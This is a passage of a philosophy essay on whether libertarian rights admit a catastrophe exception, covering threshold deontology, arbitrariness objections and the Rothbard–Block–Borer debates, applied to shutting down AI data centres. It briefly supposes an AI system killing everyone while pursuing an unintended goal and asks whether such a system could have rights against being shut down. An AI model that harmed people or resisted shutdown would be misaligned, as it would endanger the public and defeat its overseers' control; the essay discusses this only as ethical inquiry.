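In the simplest case, a person uses the system as a weapon. If someone orders it to design and release a plague, he violates the rights of everyone the plague kills, just as he would with a bomb. A minimiser can then weigh eight billion violations against the rights of the data centre's owner, and they will outweigh his rights even if he had no part in the plot. If nobody intends the harm but the developers wrongly impose the risk, they may be the violators, and stopping them might then count as defence and require no exception.

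Suppose instead that the developers take every reasonable precaution and the system kills everyone anyway, in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant to give it. On Burri's account, the system itself could violate rights only if it could have duties, because rights are claims against other persons who have corresponding duties. A falling tree has no duties, so it cannot violate a right.

In a passage that Burri quotes, Nozick describes a rational being as one that can form long-term plans, decide on the basis of abstract principles and limit its own behaviour accordingly. He uses this description to explain why people have rights, but it may also provide a test for whether a system can violate them, since a being that can limit its behaviour by principles would seem able to wrong others by breaking them. A system that only predicts what a principled agent would do might act like such a being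 and still have no more duties than a chess program. If a system really does govern itself, a minimiser may count its killings as violations, just as he counts the mob's, since he does not care whose violations he prevents. He would also have to ask whether the same capacities give the system rights against being shut down.

If the system has no duties and no human is at fault, extinction by AI is a misfortune, like the asteroid. Closing the data centre would then infringe the owner's rights without preventing any violation, and a minimiser could not justify even a small tax for safety research. He would have to rely on Volokh's looting argument, which gives officials a perverse incentive. They could not act while they kept the danger secret, but if they caused a panic by announcing it, they could tax people to prevent the resulting crimes.

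Extinction poses a further problem for minimisers because it would prevent all later rights violations. Suppose that 400,000 people are murdered every year. An accident that painlessly killed everyone would violate no rights and would prevent 400,000 murders in each year that followed. Even if we count the extinction itself as eight billion violations, the murders prevented would exceed that total after 20,000 years. Minimisers can avoid this result by limiting how far ahead they count, or by also giving weight to people's continued enjoyment of their rights, but in the second case they no longer simply minimise violations.

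A catastrophe exception based on the number of deaths, whatever their cause, avoids these difficulties. Its defender can treat the asteroid, the plague and the runaway AI system alike, without deciding whether a machine can have duties. But she has to say how many deaths justify infringing a right, and why the threshold lies there.

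## How would a catastrophe threshold work?

Anyone who believes in a catastrophe exception needs a rule for when a right gives way. The best-known attempt at one is threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, criticises the version held by Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. Moore thinks one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if this would have the best consequences, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough lives are at stake.

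Alexander and Moore, who disagree about thresholds, co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on deontological ethics. They list six ways a deontologist might respond to a catastrophe and find only two plausible: setting a threshold, and absolutism, which allows no exception. They regard the other four as evasions. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that a truly moral person would not think about doing wrong to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought that such horrors are beyond morality and that we simply act, which gives the sheriff no guidance when ten million lives depend on him.

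### Fixed and sliding thresholds

In a threshold theory, infringing a right is permissible if *B*, the harm that only the infringement would avert, is at least as great as the threshold *T*. Otherwise, the infringement is wrong.

A *fixed* threshold, *T*, is the same for every right, while a *sliding* threshold rises with the seriousness of the infringement, *S*. The simplest sliding rule is *T* = *k* × *S*, which means the averted harm must be at least *k* times as great as *S*.

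To see how the two versions differ, suppose a death counts as 10,000 points of harm, a year's ban on practising one's occupation as 500, and walking across someone's field against their will as 1. Suppose also that the fixed threshold is 1,000 deaths, or 10 million points, and that *k* is 1,000.

| Infringement | Seriousness (*S*) | Fixed threshold | Sliding threshold (1,000 × *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
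| Trespass | 1 point | 1,000 deaths | A tenth of a death |
| One year's ban on an occupation | 500 points | 1,000 deaths | 50 deaths |
| Killing | 10,000 points | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |

The two versions agree about killing but not about lesser infringements. With the fixed threshold, you may not cross a field to save 999 people, and Feinberg's hiker may not enter the cabin to keep from freezing. If we lowered the fixed threshold to one death so that the hiker could enter, the sheriff could hang an innocent man to save one other person. The sliding version avoids both results. It permits the hiker to enter and the year's ban to save 60 people, but forbids killing anyone to save those 60.

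Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, expects most threshold deontologists to prefer a sliding scale for this reason. He quotes Samantha Brennan's remark that much less must be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing him.

But a constant ratio causes problems when the numbers are very large. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, supposes that we would kill ten innocent people only if doing so saved ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He then imagines an atomic bomb that would kill 10 million innocent people but save the entire human race, which he puts at 7 billion. The ratio is only 700 to 1, so the rule forbids using the bomb. Everyone then dies, including the 10 million people whose rights the rule protected. We could let *k* fall as the numbers grow, but if we adjust the formula whenever we dislike its answer,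 we are relying on our judgement rather than the formula. Wonnell doubts that mathematical functions are the right way to think about thresholds.

A threshold theory must also say which harms count towards *B*. Cook explains that Brennan sets two conditions besides a large total. Each beneficiary must have some minimum at stake, so that no number of minor headaches could justify a killing, and at least one beneficiary must have as much to lose as the person whose right we infringe. Cook objects that the second condition has odd results. Suppose losing a thumb meets the minimum. Then we may not remove one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, but if one other person's arm is also at risk, all the thumbs count. This dispute matters for catastrophes made up of many small losses, such as a collapse in the value of savings, but not for extinction, in which everyone stands to lose their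 life.

### Reasoning past the threshold

Moore compares the threshold to a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can rise behind the dam without doing any damage until it spills over the top. Alexander and Moore note that it is unclear how we should reason once the harm has reached the threshold. On one view, consequentialism takes over completely, and officials should do whatever has the best results. On another, the constraint still weighs against each infringement, so officials must choose the least serious infringement that will avert the catastrophe.

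These views can conflict. Suppose a disease will kill 5,000 people. Officials could save all of them with a drug that they can make only by killing one innocent person. Or they could save 4,998 by banning ten bakers, whose flour carries the disease, from baking for a year. Both measures clear their sliding thresholds, which are 1,000 deaths for the killing and 500 for the ten bans together.

If officials kill, one person dies. If they impose the bans, two people die and the bakers suffer losses equivalent to half a death. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning therefore favours killing. But if the constraint against killing still has weight, officials should impose the bans, because killing would save only two additional people. A libertarian has good reason to prefer this second view, because if only consequences mattered, a sufficiently grave emergency would suspend everyone's rights at once,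 including those of people whose sacrifice would add almost nothing to the rescue.

It is also unclear whether to count victims together or one at a time. In a case Cook quotes from Alexander, a terrorist has hidden a bomb and 100 hostages. The police hold his innocent brother and sister, and they torture both because they are unsure whether he will give in if they torture only one. The case assumes that the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 100 lives, so saving the hostages justifies torturing one sibling but not two. The police have therefore acted wrongly, but it is hard to say which sibling they wronged.

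The police could have started with one sibling. If that failed, 100 lives would still be at stake, so a theory that counts victims one at a time would let the police move on to the other sibling, then to a cousin, and so on through the family. Counting victims together prevents this, but it sets very high thresholds for measures that affect many people. With the numbers above, a year's ban on 100,000 AI engineers would have to avert 5 million deaths. Extinction would meet that threshold, but many lesser disasters would not.

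### The charge of arbitrariness

Why should the threshold for killing be 1,000 deaths instead of 900 or 2,000? Ellis (1992), in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary*, argues that a threshold deontologist can't answer this. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. In Act 1 you murder one person to save one, in Act 2 you murder one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves a plane with 400 people on board. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. She then seems to accept four claims that cannot all be true:

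1. At some number of hostages, the murder changes from wrong to right.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way to specify that number.
3. That number marks the boundary between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis thinks the trouble arises because the two sides of the comparison have no common measure. Deontologists consider murder wrong whatever its results, while the case for saving the hostages depends entirely on results. He contrasts this with a speed limit. People disagree about when a driver may break the limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital, but they know what to argue about because the limit and the exception both exist to prevent death and injury.

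Some philosophers reply that a wise person can weigh such things by good judgement. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement needs considerations to work on, and nobody has said what they are. Others might reply that there is an exact number but we cannot know it. Ellis finds it hard to imagine what further fact about the 27 hostages would explain why the murder becomes right at Act 27, if it does. People who think a foetus becomes a person at some precise but unknown moment at least believe there is a fact about persons that we don't know.

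The most popular reply is that the boundary is vague. A man can go bald without any single hair's loss making him bald, and a killing might likewise become permissible without a first permissible case. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of amputating someone's arm, which is impermissible to save one other life and permissible to save a billion. She argues that if there are moral facts independent of how we think about them, the vagueness lies in those facts and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. If so, there may be no sharp threshold for Ellis and Alexander to call arbitrary.

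Ellis anticipated a reply of this kind. Any exact line between red and orange would be arbitrary, but it would fall within a range that isn't. In the hostage case, the range itself needs a justification. Saying that murder becomes permissible somewhere between 50 and 60 lives is as arbitrary as naming 56, because someone else could say between 7 and 20. Ellis seems to be right. Vagueness excuses the threshold deontologist from naming an exact number, but she still has to explain why the range lies where it does.

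In a later comment on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which Ellis quotes, Nozick wrote, "I did not imagine the transition as smooth", and likened it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of abrupt change. So he had at least some idea of what the "resulting structure" in his footnote might look like. But a sudden change makes the arbitrariness harder to accept, because one additional life can turn a grave wrong into a permissible act.

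*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) suggests a way to soften this problem. It addresses the parallel question of how much of some property a being needs for moral status. It rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague and holds that they mark moderate rather than radical shifts. A threshold deontologist could say something similar if she thinks the constraint still has weight above the threshold. The exact location would then matter less, since officials facing a catastrophe just above the threshold would still have to treat the victim's right as a strong reason against acting.

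Moore answers Alexander differently in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume edited by Heidi Hurd. He argues that thresholds look like an alien addition only if we misunderstand how constraints defeat consequences in everyday cases. The more stringent obligation prevails both when the sheriff must let ten people die and when he may act to save ten million, so someone who can explain the first result should have less difficulty with the second. This is a good reply to people who grant that consequences have some force against a constraint. An absolutist can reject it, because he needs no common scale to say that the constraint always wins. Moore also accepts that he must define stringency without presupposing the answer. Such a definition would supply the common measure that Ellis thinks we lack.

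Cook proposes finding the threshold by asking people about many cases and averaging their judgements. He agrees with Ellis that the two kinds of consideration have no common measure, but he points out that moderate deontology is supposed to represent common sense. He also replaces the single threshold with a range. The killing becomes permissible at the lower end, where people on average become unsure, and obligatory at the upper end, where they become sure again. If the range ran from 50 to 100 lives, killing would be optional when 70 lives were at stake.

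Alexander had already objected that even if nearly everyone intuitively favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should settle the matter. Cook sees no need for one, since the theory aims only to systematise our intuitions. He doubts that one culture can be closer to the truth than another about where the threshold lies, and accepts that thresholds may change as people reconsider.

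Libertarians can hardly accept this. If the strength of a man's right not to be hanged depends on his neighbours' average opinion, they could weaken it by changing their minds. Nozick denied that a majority can give itself new powers over anyone. Cook also disregards absolutists' intuitions as contrary to common sense, which would exclude many libertarians from the survey that fixes their rights. His proposal is more plausible if we treat people's judgements as evidence of where the threshold lies, instead of letting them determine it.

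The arbitrariness objection has less force against an exception for extinction, even if nobody can justify a particular number. Thomas Nagel once suggested 50 deaths as a threshold for killing an innocent person, and someone else might say 5,000 or 5 million. These thresholds give different answers in many cases, but all of them would permit one killing to save eight billion people. Arbitrariness becomes a serious problem again if the chance of extinction is small, because the expected number of deaths may then fall near someone's threshold.

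### One life short

Alexander also tries to show that thresholds lead to absurd results when the number of lives at stake is close to the threshold. Suppose again that the threshold for torture is 100 lives, and that a terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb. The police have his innocent mother, but they may not torture her because only 99 lives are at stake. A man in a wheelchair is near the bomb, where the explosion might injure him but would not kill him. The police trick him into moving closer, so that he too will die unless they find the bomb. That brings the number of lives at stake to 100, so they torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone else escapes unharmed.

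The man in the wheelchair may even have gained from the trick, since the police removed the risk of injury. Yet it seems absurd that the police could make it permissible to torture one innocent person by endangering another. Cook replies that luring the man was itself wrong, because the police used him as a means to torture someone else. He adds that luring him would have been permissible if a million lives had been at stake, because that would have been enough to justify both infringements.

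On this view, the police were wrong to use the trick, but it's still unclear what they should do once the man is beside the bomb. If they may now torture the mother, the trick has still worked. We could exclude any danger that officials create in order to reach the threshold, which would protect the mother from being tortured because of the trick. But if the man had rolled towards the bomb by accident, the police could have tortured her, and she would be right to wonder why that should depend on his steering. Any sharp threshold makes someone's treatment depend on a detail like this.

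In another case, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in separate places, each with its own bomb. The police torture his mother until he reveals the location of one hostage. Only 99 are still in danger, which is below the threshold, so it seems that the police must stop, having tortured an innocent woman to save one person. Cook answers that they should continue, because the torture is justified by the 100 people the whole process will save. He therefore accepts that if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing 50 hostages, the torture would never have been permissible.

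Cook's answer avoids the absurdity but creates a problem for longer measures. Suppose officials ban an occupation for ten years to avert a disaster, and most of the danger has passed after two. If the original total justifies the whole ban, it still justifies the last eight years, even though the remaining danger would not justify a new ban. A libertarian would want officials to reassess the ban as the danger changes, and to end it once a less serious infringement would be enough. He would then have to either accept Alexander's uncomfortable result about the 99 hostages or find a reason to treat one continuous rescue differently from a policy that officials can renew each year.

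### Does the view collapse into consequentialism?

The sliding version forbids killing one person unless doing so averts at least 1,000 times the harm. A consequentialist could reach the same verdicts by giving the harm he does himself 1,000 times the weight of other harm. The Stanford entry, citing Amartya Sen, suggests that sliding thresholds may be generally equivalent to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to one's own agency. An absolute constraint would be the limiting case, in which the weight is infinite. Nozick dismissed this use of infinite weight as a gimmick in his footnote.

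However, two theories can give the same verdicts for different reasons. The weighted consequentialist refuses to hang the innocent man because killing someone himself would make the outcome worse from his own standpoint, while the deontologist refuses because the man has a claim against him. If Cook is right that there is a range in which we may either act or refuse, the verdicts also differ, because a consequentialist has to choose the better option unless the two are exactly tied.

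Saul Smilansky thinks that anyone who lets constraints prevail in some cases and consequences in others holds a "half-and-half" position and should call herself a pluralist rather than a deontologist. If the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city is to punish an innocent person, doing so might be right, but nobody can do it *as a deontologist*. In *Deontologists Can Be Moderate* (2017), Cook replies that the two halves are far from equal. With Nagel's threshold, constraints outweigh consequences by about 50 to 1, so moderate and absolute deontologists agree in nearly every case that anyone faces. He also argues that punishing the innocent person remains wrong to some extent past the threshold, even when it is right overall.

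Cook concedes that a theory with low thresholds would be better described as pluralist. The label hardly matters by itself, but such a theory would also be open to Boaheng's objection about redistribution.

Alexander presses a related charge. Past the threshold, he says, the theory turns people into expendable resources for others. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, tries to answer him by comparing two people who each save a net 10,000 lives:

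- *Claudia*, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars, which she will hardly miss, to a charity that saves 10,000 people.
- *Janik* discovers a bomb that will kill 10,001 people. He can disarm it only with a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, and removing it will kill the bystander.

Suppose morality requires both of them to act. We admire Claudia if she gives the money happily and without hesitation, but we are appalled if Janik kills the bystander in the same spirit. We expect him to act reluctantly, to mourn, and perhaps to find a way to honour the person he killed. A theory based only on the net number of lives would not account for this difference.

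Johnson borrows the term "tragic-remorse" from Stephen de Wijze for what Janik should feel. Regret is too weak, since anyone who reads about the case might feel it. Ordinary remorse is too strong, because it implies he should have acted otherwise. De Wijze thinks people in such situations do wrong to do right. Johnson disagrees and says Janik does nothing wrong, although he infringes a constraint and compromises a person's dignity. In Thomson's terms, he infringes the bystander's right without violating it. The remorse responds to a *moral remainder*, something the right decision leaves unsettled. Nozick had a similar idea when he wrote that overridden rights leave a trace.

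Johnson also argues that respect for persons supports a threshold. Respect requires us to acknowledge the people our decision will affect, as well as to refrain from harm, and she thinks this acknowledgement is insincere if they could never change what we decide. An absolutist can mourn the 10,001 people, but no number of them would lead him to act differently. Because doing harm is worse than allowing it, the number of people at stake has to be large. Saving five dying patients does not justify a surgeon in killing a healthy one for his organs. Johnson doesn't say how many would be enough and leaves this to further reflection on cases.

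The comparison with Claudia is convincing evidence that the bystander's right survives, but less convincing evidence that the right still restrains Janik. Johnson says that tragic remorse doesn't affect which act Janik should choose, so it comes too late to protect the bystander. A stronger answer to Alexander would also limit Janik's choice. If he could disarm the bomb by breaking the bystander's arm, he would have to do that, even if a few more people died as a result. The remainder might also create duties after the emergency, such as compensating the bystander's family.

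### Property, the body and a libertarian threshold

A libertarian who accepts a threshold has to decide whether it is lower for property than for the body. Common sense suggests it is, since breaking a door is less serious than breaking a leg. But a low threshold for property would allow much of what libertarians reject. On the numbers above, saving one life is more than enough to justify a trespass. If a small tax is as serious as a trespass, a government may tax you whenever doing so saves a life, and it could fund a large public health service this way.

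Adding up the seriousness of the rights infringement across all taxpayers would help. A small tax on 100 million people would then have to avert 10 million deaths to be permissible. That requirement would rule out most public programmes but allow defence against an asteroid that would kill everyone.

A libertarian could also set a floor, so that no right gives way to anything short of a catastrophe. *T* would then be *k* × *S* or some minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 100 deaths, the threshold for both the trespass and the year's ban would be 100 deaths, and the threshold for the killing would still be 1,000. This fits Nozick's footnote better than a pure sliding scale does, because the only possible justification he mentions there for infringing side constraints is avoiding "catastrophic moral horror". The hiker would again be barred from the cabin, but Nozick might let him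 in under his separate rule that some boundary crossings are permissible with full compensation.

It is less clear whether Nozick can rank property rights below rights over the body. His theory gives some support for this ranking, because the Lockean proviso limits only property in things, and an owner can be fully compensated for a damaged door, while a dead man cannot be compensated at all. But Nozick also held that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour. If so, taking a week's earnings takes a week of the earner's life, and a property right may be as serious as a right over the body. Nozick could still set different thresholds for different infringements, but he would have to rank them by how much of a person's life they take, without assuming that property rights always matter less.

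The Stanford entry describes another libertarian view, which bases the constraint on a right not to have one's body, labour or talents used as a means without one's consent. To see whether a rescue uses someone, we can ask whether it would have worked without him. A surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs to save others uses him, because the rescue depends on his body. A bystander who diverts a trolley onto a track where it kills one worker does not use the worker, because the rescue would have succeeded even if the track had been empty.

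By this test, officials who close a dangerous data centre do not use its owner, because humanity would be just as safe if he had never built it. They could therefore justify the closure by a favourable balance of consequences, without meeting a catastrophe threshold. Forcing his engineers to work on safety research, however, would use them. Most libertarians want more protection than this test gives. An arsonist who burns down your house out of spite doesn't use you either, and Alexander and Moore point out that a theory based on using people has to explain such wrongs by their bad consequences. Nozick's ban on aggression covers the arson directly, but it would also cover the forcible closure of the data centre, so he would still need an exception to allow the closure.

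Wonnell warns that politicians could abuse any threshold because they have so much freedom to decide which acts the constraints cover and when the constraints give way. Ellis's solution to the problem of arbitrariness may offer some protection. He proposes modeling moral requirements on legislation. A law's purpose can set a reasonable range, and lawmakers then choose an arbitrary point within it. A libertarian who rejects this as an account of morality could still want the law to state a threshold before an emergency begins, so that officials couldn't lower it once they knew whom they wanted to coerce.

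## Why do some libertarians refuse any exception?

Some libertarians would reject a catastrophe threshold wherever lawmakers set it. The economist Murray Rothbard, a leading free-market anarchist, took this position in 1988, when *Liberty* magazine polled its readers on several moral dilemmas. In one, a terrorist in a shopping mall is about to drop a bomb into a crowd, and a guard's only chance of stopping him is to shoot through a hostage. Stephan Kinsella (2026), in *The Liberty Magazine Polls*, quotes Rothbard as saying that "everyone's rights are absolute" and that a guard who killed the hostage would be a murderer.

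Rothbard imagines that the hostage has a bodyguard, who also lacks a clear shot at the terrorist. The bodyguard would have to shoot the mall guard, because the mall guard is the most immediate threat to the hostage's life. The example shows that the hostage has rights too, but it doesn't settle the case. Everyone in the crowd could also have a bodyguard, and those bodyguards would all want the mall guard to fire. Rothbard has to assume that the crowd's bodyguards may not harm an innocent person to protect their clients, which is the point in dispute.

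Other absolutists argue from the meaning of "right". The legal scholar Randy Barnett, whom Warren quotes, argued against Nozick in 1977 that all violations of rights should be prohibited, because "That's what right means". Suppose you have a right to your data centre unless officials expect enough good to come from closing it. Your protection is then only as reliable as their forecasts, and you may have to argue about consequences whenever someone wants your property.

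This is a good objection to rights that yield easily, but it is less convincing against a right that yields only to prevent extinction. Such a right is still worth having because it protects people in ordinary cases, just as a fire insurance policy that excludes nuclear war still covers a kitchen fire.

### Lifeboats

Rothbard gives a fuller defence in *Lifeboat Situations*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982). He considers a sinking ship where more than eight people want the eight places in a lifeboat. Sceptics say that theories of absolute rights fail in such cases, and that we should therefore give up absolute rights altogether.

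Rothbard replies that an ethical theory should fit the way people normally live. He cites the legal maxim that "hard cases make bad law" and compares catastrophes to the case of a parent who has two drowning children and can reach only one. Most of us think a parent should save a drowning child, and this case doesn't make us abandon that principle. But the parent cannot fully follow the principle, whereas people facing a catastrophe can respect everyone's rights. The question is whether they should if everyone will die as a result.

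Rothbard also argues that property rights can resolve the lifeboat case. The boat's owner, or the captain acting for him, may allocate the places however he likes. If the owner has died without leaving instructions, the boat is temporarily unowned, and the first eight people to reach it own their places. Nobody may use force to get there first. Rothbard grants that this is harsh, but he thinks it would be worse to let someone decide whose life is worth more. He cites an English case from 1884 in which shipwrecked men killed and ate a boy. The judge, Lord Coleridge, rejected their plea of necessity and asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" The same worry applies to a catastrophe exception if the officials who gain power from an emergency also decide whether there is one. An independent court might help, although its judges would also have a personal stake in preventing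 human extinction.

Some libertarians, whom Rothbard calls "contextualists", think property rights cease to exist when a man must choose between his life and someone else's property. Rothbard thinks they confuse whether Smith, whom the owner has turned away, ought to force his way into the boat with whether he has a right to. He sets the first question aside as a matter of personal morality. Whatever its answer, he considers Smith a criminal aggressor, whom the owner may repel by force and prosecute afterwards, or may pardon.

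Rothbard's claim in the chapter is weaker than his verdict on the hostage. He says that a right never lapses and that the victim may always enforce it, but he doesn't say that infringing it is always immoral. A theft could therefore be heroic, but if Smith needed the boat to save the world, the owner could still lawfully stop him, even though everyone would die as a result.

Another of *Liberty*'s dilemmas shows that absolutism can be hard to accept in smaller emergencies too. In it, you fall from a 50th-floor balcony and catch a flagpole one floor down. The flagpole's owner opens his window and demands that you stop trespassing. A strict absolutist has to say that climbing in would violate the owner's rights. Ross Overbeek, writing in the magazine in 2008, called it silly to argue for letting go.

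Ayn Rand shared Rothbard's impatience with such examples. In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1963), she writes that "men do not live in lifeboats". She defines an emergency as an unchosen, unexpected event, limited in time, that makes human survival impossible, such as a flood or a shipwreck. She thinks people in an emergency should volunteer to help strangers if the danger to themselves is small, but need not spend their lives looking for people to rescue.

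Unlike Rothbard, Rand gives emergencies their own rules of conduct, but these rules are about generosity, and she doesn't say that you may take someone else's boat. Her definition of an emergency fits AI badly, since developers choose to build their systems and a research ban could last for decades. It does suggest that emergency measures should end once normal conditions return, a limit that supporters of an exception might adopt.

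Rothbard and Rand are right that we shouldn't derive everyday rules from shipwrecks, but a catastrophe exception wouldn't change those rules. And if emergencies are too unusual to tell us much about normal life, it may be an equally poor guide to them.

### Martians and a Coke machine

Walter Block, an economist and fellow anarchist, thought absolutists needed a better answer. In *Is There an “Anomalous” Section of the Laffer Curve?*, Block (2010) supposes that taxes are so high that cutting the rate would increase the government's revenue. Libertarians favour tax cuts, but in Block's story the US government uses the extra money to attack Mars, and the all-powerful Martians respond by destroying the Earth. He tells the same story about legalising drugs, which the government could then tax, and about ending the draft, which had helped turn Americans against the Vietnam War.

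Block also describes a scene from the film *Dr. Strangelove* in which a man has to make a telephone call to prevent a nuclear war, but nobody has any coins. When the man proposes shooting open a Coke machine to get some, another character objects that the machine is private property. Block reports that this gets perhaps the biggest laugh in the film, and he takes the laughter seriously as an objection to libertarianism.

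Block refuses to let the Earth perish. He proposes that libertarianism is a theory of how to punish people who break the non-aggression principle. In his view, the libertarians who stop the tax cut have in effect stolen from taxpayers. He thinks the world should give them a ticker-tape parade and then punish them to the full extent of the law. They will accept the punishment, he says, because they still revere the principle.

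Block concedes two weaknesses. The Martians might threaten to destroy the Earth if anyone punishes the rescuers, and then he can't both save the planet and keep his theory. The philosopher David Gordon also asked him why anyone should punish a hero. Block replies that the hero broke the principle, but he admits that this is "not fully convincing" when breaking it was good.

Bryan Caplan, who later used the asteroid case to argue against Volokh, replied to Block in February 2010 with *Block's Epicycle*, a post now on his blog Bet On It. The title refers to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make their theory fit what they saw. Caplan thinks every absolute moral theory has devastating counterexamples, unless it is as trivial as "Always do the right thing". He urges Block to treat libertarianism as a presumption instead.

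A presumption holds until someone gives a good enough reason to set it aside, just as a court presumes a defendant innocent until the prosecution proves its case. Anyone who wants to shoot the Coke machine must justify doing so, and saving the world is an adequate justification. Caplan's view is simpler than Block's theory, but he doesn't say how strong the reason must be, so his view needs an account of thresholds too.

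Kris Borer then defended the non-aggression principle in *Risking Aggression* (2010), published in the same journal as Block's article. Borer begins with a parody in which Block's writings provoke the government into taxing people to pay for propaganda. They might even drive it to start a war that kills everyone, so perhaps it would be heroic to bully Block into retirement.

According to Borer, the principle requires us to use property as its owner prefers. If the owner of the Coke machine would rather save the world, shooting the machine doesn't violate his rights. If he is absent, the rescuer has to guess what he would prefer, and may be punished for guessing wrong, like a man who kisses a woman without asking first. The guess is usually easy, since the owner will die too if nobody makes the phone call. Borer can therefore allow shooting the machine in nearly every realistic version of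 the case.

If the owner of the vending machine refuses, Borer forbids breaking it, even to prevent eight billion deaths. He denies that this must lead to a worse outcome, because he thinks we can't compare one person's gains with another's losses. But if such comparisons are impossible, he can't show that sparing the machine is better either. It is also hard to believe that we can't tell whether eight billion deaths are worse than a broken vending machine.

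In *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP* (2010), Block answers Borer and Caplan. He makes the case harder by supposing that the Martians will kill everyone unless we kill one innocent person. He thinks a hero should do it, but that "this savior must himself be put to death, after he is thanked". He accuses Borer of being too willing to give up mankind. He also argues that Caplan's presumption leads down a slippery slope. If we may infringe rights to save the entire human race, we will have to ask whether we may do so to save all but one person, or all but two. Block says that eventually any good cause will be enough, and libertarianism will be finished.

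### How slippery is the slope?

Borer had already used a similar argument against Block. He says that once we accept one violation of the principle, there is "no logical limit" to the violence we can justify. To save the world, we might push the machine's owner aside, kill him if he resists, and then kill the libertarians who defend him. In the end we might kill everyone except one person, since one survivor is better than none.

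This is a problem for someone who cares only about the number of survivors, but a threshold theory forbids the killing long before that point. If killing one person is permitted only when it saves at least a thousand, nobody may kill nearly eight billion people to save the last one. Block's version has a different flaw. Saving all but two people is almost as good a reason to act as saving everyone, but it doesn't follow that saving five people is almost as good a reason too.

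The argument is more persuasive as a prediction about politics, like Wonnell's warning that politicians could abuse any threshold. Borer thinks supporters of a minimal state fail to restrain their "limited" governments because they have already allowed some aggression. This is a serious reason to distrust an exception, but it depends on consequences. An absolutist who relies on it has to compare the harm officials would do with the harm they might prevent, and if that harm is extinction, the comparison could favor an exception.

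Block also moves further from absolute rights than Caplan needs to. In a footnote to his rejoinder, he says that if he had to choose between keeping the draft and letting the US government kill more people in Vietnam, he would reluctantly keep the draft, because he wants to minimize violations of the principle. This is a utilitarianism of rights, which someone who holds a strong presumption in favor of rights can reject.

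Block sometimes accepts that a libertarian can allow exceptions. In *Natural Rights, Human Rights, and Libertarianism* (2015), he counts the economist Milton Friedman as a libertarian, though only barely, because Friedman treated violations of the principle as exceptions to it.

### Can Block thank and punish the same person?

Block says in the 2015 article that libertarianism contains no command to obey the non-aggression principle, only the claims that breaking it is illicit and that the victims or their heirs may insist on punishment. Borer finds this incoherent. A landowner who says he doesn't care whether you walk on his land, but will punish you if you do, evidently does care.

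Whether Borer is right depends on what the rescuer has to suffer. If he only has to pay for the Coke machine, there is no puzzle, since a city can charge for parking without wanting people to stop. But executing someone condemns what he did, so Block wants a court to condemn the hero for killing an innocent person when Block also wants him to do it.

Block could borrow Rothbard's distinction between morality and law. The hero would follow his conscience and kill, although the law forbids it, and accept the penalty as a civil disobedient might. This is coherent, because a good person can have reason to break a good law. But Block says such rescues are compatible with libertarianism itself, so he can't approve of them only on moral grounds while condemning them under libertarian law.

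He could instead say that the punishment belongs to the victim, who keeps a claim to retribution no matter how well things turn out. But he would then be treating the killing as both a permissible infringement and a violation. If the hero acted permissibly, he may owe the victim's family compensation, but it is hard to see why he should owe them his life.

In a passage that Borer quotes, Rothbard says police may use force on a suspect at their own risk. If the suspect turns out to be guilty, they go free, but if he is innocent, they face prosecution as criminals. This is only a partial precedent for Block's hero, because the officer is betting that the suspect is guilty, while the hero knows that his victim is innocent.

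Punishment might also prevent the rescue. Block concedes in a footnote that some people will act heroically only if they face no legal repercussions. How much a penalty deters them depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If extinction is certain, a potential rescuer will die even if he does nothing, so he loses little by saving his family and being executed for it. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, he has a 90 percent chance of surviving by doing nothing but faces certain death by acting. The death penalty therefore deters rescuers most when the danger is uncertain, as it is with AI.

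This deterrence can also be useful, because officials would be slower to invent emergencies if they had to lose their own money or freedom as a result. Block similarly separates "good" violations from policies such as the minimum wage, whose supporters would never agree that they deserve punishment. His proposal therefore works better as a safeguard against the slippery slope than as a theory of rights.

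But breaking the law and accepting punishment afterward works poorly for a rescue that takes years. Shooting a Coke machine takes only a moment, whereas a research ban needs inspectors and police for as long as the danger lasts. If courts jailed these enforcers after their first raid, few people would replace them. The public might then have to pardon them to keep the ban going, which is much like the Martians' second threat.

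### The mad scientist and the Martian blackmailers

Warren avoids Block's difficulties by relying on self-defence. He would kill a mad scientist to save the world but would not torture an innocent child to satisfy Martian blackmailers. The scientist has begun an aggressive action, which makes him liable to defensive force. Proportionate force used to stop him doesn't wrong him, so it infringes none of his rights and requires no catastrophe exception.

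The Martians are the aggressors, so Warren could consistently allow force against them, but the child threatens nobody, and torturing her would infringe her rights. We can tell defence from an exception by asking whether the force would still be permissible if only one life were at stake. You may kill a man to stop him from murdering a single person. But even people who would torture the child to save the world would not torture her to save one stranger, so their case for torturing her depends on the size of the catastrophe.

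Warren's view is more coherent than Block's, but it has serious drawbacks. The owner of the Coke machine isn't an aggressor either, so if he refuses to let anyone shoot it, self-defence doesn't justify shooting it. Warren also admits that his idea of aggressive action would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". An AI developer who hopes to cure diseases may resemble a reckless experimenter more than a mad scientist.

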